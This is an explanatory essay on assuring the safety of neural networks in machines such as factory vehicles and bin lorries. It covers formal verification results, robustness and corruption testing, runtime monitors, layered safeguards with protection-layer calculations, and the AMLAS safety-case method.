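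The prior may be the hardest part to justify for a camera. Salako and Muhammad support the belief that no network is perfect by citing an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. The same evidence makes it harder to be 90% confident in a miss rate of one in 10,000. The two networks in the 2025 comparison missed about 5% of foreground pedestrians in single images, so an assessor would need good evidence that using several images per encounter lowers the miss rate enough.

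## What can proofs, robustness tests and explanations add?

Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs chosen for the test, while formal verification can show how it behaves on every input in a stated range. Robustness tests check for failures close to known inputs, and explanation methods try to identify the reasons for an output. All three can reveal problems that don't show up in an overall miss rate, but for a camera that protects people, none of them yet replaces testing on realistic encounters.

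### How a proof works

The developer writes a property, which is a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The verifier may also run out of time without an answer.

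Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Here relu is the common unit function that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the output is safe if y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first relu lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because the method treats the two relus as independent. They can't both reach 1, since one requires a = 1 and b = 0 and the other requires a = 0 and b = 1.

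Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If a ≥ b, the second unit is zero and y = a − b. If a < b, the first unit is zero and y = b − a. Both differences are at most 1, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A tighter bound can sometimes avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1, because a and b cancel. In a large network the terms rarely cancel so completely, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

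Splitting can also be very slow. Each unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce about a billion. Modern verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to calculate and split only where those bounds fail. The general problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What verifiers can prove now

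The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's decision table was larger than 2 GB even after developers had thinned it out about 180-fold, so researchers trained small networks to reproduce it. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of early versions of these networks. Each network had only 300 neurons, but some checks took days and others never finished.

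The same problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a "solved" problem can be one in which the network breaks the property.

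The competition had 24 regular sets of problems in 2026, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Counter-example | Unsolved |
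|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | Estimate responds correctly to changes in sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | Settings break the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
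| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | Answer survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Answer survives changes to selected pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Answer survives a shift of 1/255 in every pixel's brightness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

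*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. The VGG16 result shows that this limit is out of date, at least for some properties. Size is also a poor predictor of difficulty. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but use more complicated arithmetic, and the winner failed on more than a third of the transformer problems.

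The 94% is not the share of industrial networks that are provably safe, because participants vote on which problem sets to include and some sets deliberately leave out easy problems. The properties to be proved can also be very modest. In the indoor recognition set, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a bin lorry shakes.

The aircraft-parts networks come from Collins Aerospace and are closer to real industrial use, since their output could help decide when to replace a bearing or a pump. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) cites work on a network and conventional controller code for a cooling tower at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes proofs of robustness for networks that estimate an aircraft's position from runway images.

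### What a proof leaves open

A property proved of a network's individual outputs may not capture the hazard, because advice that is acceptable at each moment can still steer an aircraft into trouble over a whole encounter. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper that analysed early ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, with the aircraft's motion included, and found them unsafe. Engineers can prove properties of the network and a model of the machine together, but the result then also depends on the accuracy of that model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that researchers have done this for an emergency braking system.

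With cameras, the problem is more basic because nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a person". Developers usually prove instead that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to one labelled photograph. If the network misses a crouching man in the original photograph, such a proof only shows that it also misses him in the slightly changed versions. The current challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale and the limited range of properties that people can express.

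**Does the region cover real inputs?** Christensen and colleagues checked simplified collision avoidance networks at every point of a grid and stored the wrong answers in a lookup table. The networks were right for at least 97% of the points, and the table corrects the rest. This guarantee covers only the grid points, but aircraft also fly between them. In an earlier version of this approach, other researchers avoided the gap by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and checking the whole of each box.

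A proof about a model may not hold for the installed program, because most verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round. For example, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in ordinary double precision can give 0 instead of 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular computers. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A supplier is very unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but ordinary rounding can still change an answer that is close to the limit. A developer can reduce this risk by proving the property with some margin.

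Verifiers can be wrong too. Two established verifiers gave 94 and 58 incorrect or unsupported answers in the 2026 competition. A third, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers count a "proved" answer as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and the people who set these problems had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so some of its 200 proofs may be wrong. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that the part of their verifier that divides up the inputs works correctly. If that part skipped a piece of the input region, the verifier could miss a counterexample there.

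Finally, these proofs require the network's weights. A factory that buys a sealed camera can't verify it without the supplier's help.

### Proving something about fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, wanted a region that contained realistic bad weather. Allowing every pixel to change enough to turn day into night would also include images that no camera could produce. They instead took pairs of simulated images from the same position on a road, one clear and one in fog, and blended them:

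x(s) = x(clear) + s × (x(fog) − x(clear)), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has one unknown per position instead of thousands. It calculated how far the blend could shift the steering of four networks, the largest with 101,888 ReLU units. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces to tighten the bounds on this shift. They averaged the shift along the route and compared it with the steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds, then did the same for night and low sun.

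On a simulated highway, the proofs agreed with test drives in all six informative cases. On the second road, which was harder, a network trained only on clear images would have passed a check done only at full-strength fog and low sun, but its average shift exceeded the limit at lower strengths (s). In fog, the shift was 0.69 times the limit at full strength but reached 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60.

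The car left its lane in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the failures predicted at intermediate strengths. I don't find this convincing, because the test drives used the full-strength conditions, where the calculated shift was within the limit. The drives suggest that the average shift can miss real failures. Nobody has yet checked the predicted failures by driving in the intermediate conditions.

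The method also did not certify another network in fog and at night, although the network drove well in both. In the region, the fog could change strength from one position to the next in whatever way was worst for the steering, which is harsher than the conditions in any of the drives.

### Robustness tests

An adversarial attack keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. A simple version changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

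x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the error, and the sign shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel increases it. Stronger attacks adjust the pixels repeatedly in smaller steps. The altered image can look the same as the original to a person and still get a completely different answer from the network.

An attack can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence of robustness. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately basic verifier that relied on repeating this kind of attack found 1,007 counterexamples, while the winner found 1,182. On networks that researchers had built to hide their counterexamples, the basic verifier found none and the winner found 45.

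The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends considering who could attack the system and who would be hurt. If the only possible victims are the attackers, developers may in some cases leave out protection against attacks. Random noise is much less likely than a deliberate attack to produce the worst combination of changes, but TR 5469 warns that even without an attacker, noise or a hardware fault could shift the output noticeably.

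A fenced machine with a local camera may therefore need little adversarial testing. A bin lorry may need more because it works in public, attackers can fool networks with stickers on real objects, and a crew tired of false stops has a motive to defeat the camera. Defeating it could lead to injury of a colleague who wasn't involved.

For most plants, natural corruptions such as dirt, glare, blur and vibration matter more. Developers can add each one to the test images at several strengths and measure the miss rate. If a network misses 1% of people when the lens is clean, 2% when it is slightly dirty and 15% when it is very dirty, engineers can schedule cleaning or make the machine stop before the lens gets that dirty.

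Artificial corruption has to affect the network as real corruption would. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog that matched the simulator's fog reasonably well, but the formula's fog affected the network far more strongly. Artificial fog that affected the network less than real fog does would be more dangerous, because the network could pass the test and then fail in real fog. The corrupted copies also add little to a statistical test, since they all show the same encounter.

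### Heat maps and extracted rules

A heat map marks the parts of an image that influenced the output most. One method, RISE, needs no access to the network's weights. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the network's score each time. A pixel gets a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

Heat maps can reveal faults that a test set misses, such as a network that has learned to detect orange jackets instead of crouching people. A heat map that highlights only the jacket would suggest this fault but wouldn't prove it, because the jacket also covers most of the person's body. The developers would then know to test the network on photographs of somebody crouching in dark clothes.

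Rule extraction produces rules that people can read instead of a picture. Developers might train a small decision tree to imitate the network, then review its branches. If the tree agrees with the network on 98% of inputs and the network stays in the machine, the review doesn't cover the other 2%, which might include most of the crouching people. Replacing the network with the tree avoids this problem because engineers have then reviewed the logic that will run. However, decision trees for real applications quickly become too complicated to understand.

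TR 5469 doesn't accept a partial explanation as sufficient justification for safe behaviour, because engineers may understand what the middle layers of a network do while something unexplained in another layer changes the result. An explanation can also be clear and coherent but wrong. Kurd and Kelly wanted assessors to know what function the network had learned, and a heat map for one image shows far less than that.

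Supporters of explanation methods can reply that without these methods, assessors often have little except test results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* identifies a critical gap in monitoring the features a network computes between its input and output, and uses tools to examine these features in a network that locates runways. TR 5469 itself recognises that explanations help developers find errors and compare models. Explanations can also help investigators after an accident if the machine recorded the images.

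I think both positions are right, because finding a fault takes much less evidence than showing that no dangerous fault remains. One heat map can reveal that the network relies on orange jackets, but we can't tell what it will do with the next image even if a thousand heat maps look sensible.

### Which components suit each method?

Proofs give the strongest evidence for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as temperature, pressure and speed, because engineers can state the whole operating range and say which outputs are safe within it. If the only requirement is that a valve stays between 20% and 60% open, a limit in ordinary code is simpler than a proof. A proof is more valuable when the requirement compares outputs for different inputs, which a fixed limit can't enforce. For example, a higher pressure must never make the network open a vent less.

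Corruption tests suit cameras and other sensors with many inputs, provided that developers can list what degrades the signal and reproduce it accurately. They can give good evidence about the effects of a dirty lens, but very little about a posture missing from the collected images. Adversarial tests are most useful when someone has both the opportunity and a motive to fool the camera.

Rules extracted from a neural network give strong evidence of safety when they are few enough to review and are used in place of the network. This is plausible for a controller with four sensors but very unlikely for a camera system. Heat maps don't give strong evidence of safety for any component, but they can help developers of camera systems decide what to test next.

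## Can other safeguards make up for an unproven network?

If engineers can't show that a network is reliable enough by itself, they can put other safeguards around it. This often works well, but they also need evidence that the safeguards work, and the safeguards help much less if they fail in the same conditions as the network.

### Remove, isolate or decline

In autumn 2000, members of a University of York mailing list on safety-critical systems discussed what to do about intelligent systems. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* summarises the advice of four of them for engineers whose customers wanted AI straight away. The engineers should consider redesigning the system without the AI. If the customer won't allow that, they should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, and if there is no reasonable way to do so,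 they should withdraw from the project. One of the four, Peter Ladkin, argued that under professional codes engineers may refuse a contract for something impossible, but must tell the customer that it is impossible.

Engineers would first ask whether the driverless factory vehicle needs the camera. If the customer insists on it, they could use the network for steering and keep the laser scanner controlling the brake. They would reject a vehicle whose brake relied on the camera alone.

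Testing and verification have improved a lot since 2000, but the rule is still a sensible default because following it doesn't require knowing how often the network fails. Isolation is also part of current standards work. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance part of TS 22440 is to cover conventional safety functions that keep a system with AI safe.

### A backup and a switch

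The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 favors designs that can tolerate a network's failure over designs that rely only on improving the network. Clause 10.2 describes three such architectures: a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the network's outputs, and several networks that vote. Designers can also combine them.

With a backup, the network controls the machine until a monitor detects a problem. A switch then hands control to a conventional controller or cuts the power. The developers have to show that the backup is safe, that the switch works, and that the monitor detects dangerous errors early enough, which is usually the hardest to show.

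Timing matters because a moving machine can't stop instantly. A vehicle travelling at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the vehicle travels another metre first, so the monitor has to start reacting while the vehicle is at least 3 metres from the person.

A monitor can examine the network's inputs, its outputs or the values inside it. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. Limits on the outputs can catch impossible values, but many wrong answers fall within the limits. The network's confidence is a poor guide because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor may itself be a trained network, in which case, under TR 5469, developers should consider how independent it is of the main one.

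### A supervisor that limits the outputs

A supervisor lets the network choose freely within a set of safe actions. For a valve, this may just mean a minimum and a maximum opening, like the fixed rules at Yokkaichi. A vehicle needs a limit that depends on its speed and surroundings:

h = d − v² / 2a

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v is the speed, and a is the deceleration the brakes can guarantee. The vehicle can stop in time if h is zero or more. The supervisor lets the network set the speed while h is well above zero, and applies the brakes before h reaches zero.

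If the obstacle is stationary, braking at a shrinks the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so h stays constant and never becomes negative. Control engineers call h a barrier function.

The proof fails if its assumptions are wrong. A person walking towards the vehicle reduces d faster than the formula allows. A heavy load might cut the deceleration from 1 to 0.6 m/s², which would lengthen the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 2 to 3.3 metres. The supervisor also needs to get d from something other than the network. If the network supplies d and misses a person, the supervisor will calculate that the vehicle has enough room to stop.

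TR 5469 warns that if the limits are very tight, the network may end up behaving like the limiter, which leaves little reason to have the network.

Supervision works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Adelard suggest testing an AI's planned actions on a digital copy of the plant before carrying them out. Even a network that usually produces bad plans could then be useful, as long as the check reliably rejects them.

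### Several networks that vote

If three networks that detect people each miss one person in 100, the benefit of combining them depends on the voting rule and on how often they miss the same people.

| When the machine stops | People missed if the networks fail independently | People missed if all three share 10% of their misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least two networks detect a person | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 800 |
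| Any network detects a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The rule that stops for any detection is safer, but it could nearly triple the number of false stops. It also depends much more on the detectors missing things independently. If they share only a tenth of their misses, the combination misses about a thousand times as often as it would if they were independent.

TR 5469 suggests reducing shared failures by using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, computers and sensors. Of these, different sensors probably help most in detecting a person in deep shadow, because three networks that receive the same dark image may all lack the information they need.

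Developers can test for shared failures by running the networks on the same encounters. Suppose two networks each miss 100 people in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person about once. If 10% of each network's misses have a common cause, both will miss the same person about 11 times. TR 5469 also allows developers to use simulation to argue that there are no common failures, but simulation can't reveal a shared weakness to something the simulator leaves out, such as dirt on the lenses.

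### How well do monitors work?

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for nuclear systems. An environment monitor checks that conditions suit the network, for example that there is enough light. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the network, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs.

The monitors should keep the system within an operating envelope that is both safe and effective. For example, if a vehicle is safe below 1 m/s and its supplier has tested the camera down to 200 lux, the owner could limit its speed to 0.8 m/s and run it only in light of at least 300 lux. Adelard also suggest changing the environment, for example by adding lights, when unsuitable inputs would be too hard to recognise automatically.

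Recognising them is often very hard. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles, the second compared properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The table shows what their results on 2,212 synthetic images imply.

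| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of the images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. (The test was strict, and an answer counted as wrong if the network found the runway but marked its position too loosely.)

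Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images. Medium blur, like looking through frosted glass, raised the network's error rate to 39%, but the image-property monitor rejected only 19% of the images. With strong noise, the monitor rejected every image, which is safe but leaves the aircraft without a working runway detector. They concluded that systems with these monitors are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

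Monitors for networks that detect people have had mixed results. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a network that found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. In the images that three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs accepted, the network found only about 65%. It found 84.5% in the images accepted by a new monitor, trained on examples of the network's successes and failures.

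The new monitor helped less under changed conditions. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, although these included cartoons and tattoos, which matter little in a factory. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, which contradicts its results.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that detect gradual changes across many inputs instead of checking each one separately. Such a monitor could alert a factory that its camera images are slowly losing contrast, but it would not stop a vehicle when a person is in front of it.

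Adelard advise against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. They also warn against treating a network's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This advice seems right given the results above.

### Can a person supervise the network?

When a monitor detects a problem, Adelard expects it to hand over to a person in most cases, rather than to a conventional system. If a conventional system could work out the right answer for every input, the AI would be unnecessary.

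A person can approve each important decision before the AI acts, or watch it work and intervene. Adelard consider approval the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but approval is far too slow for braking a vehicle. Watching may also be too slow. If a remote operator takes three seconds to notice a person and press stop, a vehicle at 2 m/s travels 6 metres before it starts braking and 8 metres before it stops.

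If the operator's screen shows only the network's map of obstacles, a person the network missed looks the same as empty floor. Showing the raw camera picture would help, but only if the operator keeps watching it through hours without an incident.

Supervision is more useful when there is time to investigate. Adelard want operators to be able to see logs and recent changes, and to correct an output or return the system to a trusted state. This could work well for a slow process like the Yokkaichi column.

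### HSE's guided vehicle study

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) applied four established risk assessment methods to an imaginary factory vehicle. HSE funded the work, but it isn't HSE policy. The vehicle carries materials and finished parts between machines and doesn't run on fixed tracks. An AI "black box" makes all the steering and speed decisions using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

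He began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a conventional HAZOP, a team combines guide words such as "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, and asks what could cause each change and what would follow. Molloy (2022) had already adapted the method to the perception systems of autonomous machines, and Chambers added guide words for AI.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Recommended action |
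|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The AI classifies a reflective floor as open space | Glare or a badly calibrated sensor | Check sensor data during operation; test in all likely conditions |
| Bias amplification | The AI detects dark objects poorly | Too little variety in the training data | Add rare and varied scenes |
| Overconfidence | The vehicle attempts a risky manoeuvre around an obstacle | Nobody properly validated the confidence scores | Allow for uncertainty in path planning |
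| Drift | The vehicle moves erratically as performance degrades | Changed surroundings or ageing equipment | Detect drift during operation |
| Generalisation failure | The AI responds badly to a new arrangement of obstacles | Too few unfamiliar scenes in training | Improve the simulation |

These words are useful prompts, but the team still has to think of the reflective floor.

Chambers next used failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists how each part can fail and ranks the failures. Chambers scored each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. Misinterpreting the surroundings scored highest, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, followed by contaminated training data at 216, failure to settle on a path at 168, and an attack on the sensors at 160.

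A small change in one score can change the ranking. The attack has the highest severity score, 10, but ranks last because its frequency score is only 2. Raising the frequency score to 3 would bring the attack's overall score to 240 and move it into second place. The scores are best used to start a discussion about what to fix first.

Chambers also drew a fault tree, which starts from a collision and works back to its causes. Insufficient or biased training data appears in two places in the tree, so one bad dataset could cause more than one part of the system to fail.

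### The protection layer calculation

Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. Engineers multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each protection layer, then compare the result with a target. Chambers worked through two scenarios.

| | Drift causes a navigation error | A person unexpectedly enters the path |
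|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Internal anomaly detection | PFD 0.1 | PFD 0.1 |
| Remote operator | PFD 0.1 | Not used |
| Safety laser scanners | Not used | PFD 0.01 |
| Lidar collision avoidance with a separate AI | PFD 0.01 | PFD 0.01 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop, pressed by an operator | PFD 0.1 | Not used |
| Barriers | Not used | PFD 0.1 |
| Estimated collisions | 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁷ a year |
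| Target | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year |

Both estimates are ten times better than their targets. But simply multiplying the PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) listed independence among the method's rules in a presentation on how to count operator actions. Chambers assessed whether each layer was independent and raised doubts about some, such as an anomaly detector trained on data similar to the main AI's. He concluded that engineers can't assume independence, but he still multiplied the PFDs as if the layers were independent.

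In the drift scenario, let e be the chance that nobody presses the emergency stop when the remote operator has failed to act. Let c be the chance that the anomaly detector fails when the lidar system has failed. The collision frequency is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × c × e = 10⁻⁴ × c × e a year

Independence means that c and e are both 0.1. The table shows what happens if they are higher.

| Assumption | c | e | Collisions a year | Compared with the target |
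|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | Ten times better |
| The two operator layers fail together | 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Just at the target |
| Each pair of layers is partly dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 times too high |
| The operator layers fail together, and the anomaly detector fails whenever lidar does | 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | Ten times too high |

The safeguards that rely on an operator could easily fail together. Chambers treats the emergency stop as independent because its wiring doesn't depend on the AI software, but somebody still has to notice the danger and press the button. If the same tired person is responsible for both safeguards, the second adds very little protection.

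The lidar system's independence is also doubtful. Chambers credits it with a different type of sensor and algorithm, but the vehicle already uses lidar for navigation, and in the scenario with a person, the safety scanners use laser light too. If the lidar system failed whenever the scanners did, the estimate would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ a year, which is ten times the target.

The initiating frequencies may also be too low. A network that has drifted can repeat the same mistake until someone corrects it. If each episode of drift causes 20 navigation errors, the first estimate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the target, even if the layers are independent. In the other scenario, 0.1 a year means one person in the path every ten years, which seems very rare for a factory. If that figure already counts only people who got past the barriers, the calculation shouldn't count the barriers again.

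### What would show that the layers are independent?

Engineers can start by identifying what the layers share, including power supplies, software, sensors, training data and people. Replacing the lidar AI with a conventional safety scanner would remove several of these shared dependencies. Where protection depends on operators, the factory could assign the two actions to different people who see the vehicle from different positions, and run unannounced drills to measure how often both fail.

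The most direct evidence for the detector and the lidar system would come from cases in which lidar has failed. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in no more than 10% of these cases, engineers would need to see it work in 29 out of 29 independent cases. If lidar fails once in 100 encounters, they would need about 2,900 encounters to find that many. They could cover the lidar sensor to create failures more quickly, but this would test the detector under only one cause of lidar failure.

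If they can't get this evidence, they can leave the anomaly detector out of the calculation. With the other layers still independent, the first scenario comes to 10⁻⁵ a year, which just meets the target.

### Tasks with no conventional equivalent

The rule from 2000 relies on conventional protection, which some tasks don't seem to have. A scanner in an open yard can detect an object but may not be able to tell a person from a bin. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks.

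Designers can often change the task. If a reversing lorry can stop for anything in its path, it doesn't have to distinguish people from other obstacles. The site operator can also separate people from vehicles or reduce vehicle speeds. With braking at 1 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s stops in 2 metres, while one travelling at 0.5 m/s stops in about 13 centimetres.

These changes don't always work. A bin lift has to operate while bins are in the danger zone, and refusing to fit a camera because nobody can prove it reliable would leave the crew in the same danger as before. Suppose a camera stops the lift for 90% of the people who would otherwise be caught. If the crew behaved as before, these accidents would fall by 90%. If they came to trust the camera and leaned in three times as often, accidents would still fall by 70%, but if they leaned in ten times as often, accidents wouldn't fall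 at all.

The rule is therefore too strict for a network that only adds protection, as long as the other safeguards stay in place and the owner watches for this kind of overreliance. Industry and HSE are already working on such systems. The Construction Index's *New guidance on hazard detection tech* (2025) reports that an industry group has published more than 50 pages of advice on cameras and sensors that recognise people near construction machines. HSE's *Annual science review* describes work to strengthen AI standards for systems that detect people.

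The rule is much more convincing when a network would replace a person or a conventional safeguard. For example, if a company wants a heavy driverless loader to work among pedestrians with only a camera and a network to protect them, an engineer who can't keep people away from the machine should decline the job.

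## How is the safety case built, judged and kept valid after changes?

A safety case combines test results, safeguards and perhaps some proofs into one argument that the machine is safe. An assessor has to accept this argument, and someone has to keep it valid when the lamps, the camera or the network changes.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, from the University of York, is probably the most fully developed public method for building the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage ends with an argument template that the developers fill in, and the six completed templates form the safety case for the network. The method could be applied, for example, to the driverless factory vehicle in Hall 2, whose camera has to detect people in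 time for the brake to work.

The scoping stage connects the network to the hazard. The claim might be that the camera and network report anyone in the vehicle's path who is at least five metres away. The evidence is the hazard analysis used to set that distance, along with descriptions of the hall and the vehicle. The requirement doesn't mention images or error rates, because it has to apply to any detection technology. If the vehicle also has a laser scanner, the developers can set a less demanding requirement for the network.

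The next stage turns "report anyone in the path" into requirements a developer can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the examples of locating a feature to within 5 pixels and identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 whatever their pose. The developer claims that these numbers preserve the intent of the original requirement. To support this claim, experts can review the numbers, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose camera only just meets them and check that it still stops. "Accuracy" has to mean the share of people detected, because if only 1% of images contain a person, a network that never reports anyone is right for 99% of images.

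At the data stage, the team claims that the datasets are good enough to build and test a network that meets those requirements. The evidence is a check of each dataset against written data requirements, plus a log of how the team collected and prepared the images. If the camera sits 40 cm above the floor, photographs taken at head height are of little use. Labels also need care. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

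The learning stage covers how the developers built the network. They claim that they chose a suitable type of model, tuned it properly and followed a sound process. They support these claims with internal test results and a development log. If two versions pass, one better at detecting crouching people and the other better at detecting people carrying boxes, the log should record which one the team chose and why.

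Verification is a separate examination by people sufficiently independent of the developers. It supports the claim that the network meets each requirement on inputs the developers never saw. Every requirement needs at least one test or proof, and a log has to show how the team kept the verification data hidden from the developers. Whoever collects that data should try to find inputs that make the network fail. The results also have to make sense to a safety engineer. For example, an engineer learns little about the effect of dust on the lens from a proof that the network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by 0.06.

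At deployment, the claim is that the requirements still hold once the network is in the vehicle and for as long as it runs. The evidence includes tests of the whole vehicle in realistic scenarios and a log of the errors developers predict, with a safe response to each. The factory could also run the camera in "shadow" for a few months, recording its output without connecting it to the brake, while the laser scanner protects people. Each time the scanner stops for a person and the camera reports nobody, the factory gets a test result without running a separate test.

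### What a complete diagram can hide

AMLAS is used well beyond York. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, which developers can use as an example.

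The original guidance concentrates on supervised learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as an example. One unresolved problem is that the reward function, which developers write during the learning stage, also influences which situations the program explores and therefore what data it learns from. If the engineers at Yokkaichi changed how their controller scores its actions, they might have to redo the data argument as well.

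The main weakness is that developers can complete every step with poor material. AMLAS lets them write a justification when a dataset falls short of its requirements. That is sensible because no dataset is perfect, but a developer can complete the step by writing "people rarely lie down in Hall 2" instead of supplying 500 images of people lying down.

Doubts also accumulate across the six stages, which the diagram does not show. If an assessor is 95% confident in each stage's claim, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six claims are true is about 74%.

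Hawkins and colleagues also leave some of the hardest claims undeveloped. Developers have to show that the test setup resembles the real vehicle, and that any mathematical model used in a proof behaves like the real network, but the guidance doesn't explain how. It refers them elsewhere for evidence that the network keeps performing in service. The argument assumes the hazard analysis is right. York's later guidance on whole systems, SACE, sits above AMLAS and has eight stages of its own, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

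Under AMLAS, a weak justification is at least written down, so it seems an assessor can find it and reject it. But the method has no pass marks, so a good deal depends on the assessor.

### The first nuclear sandbox

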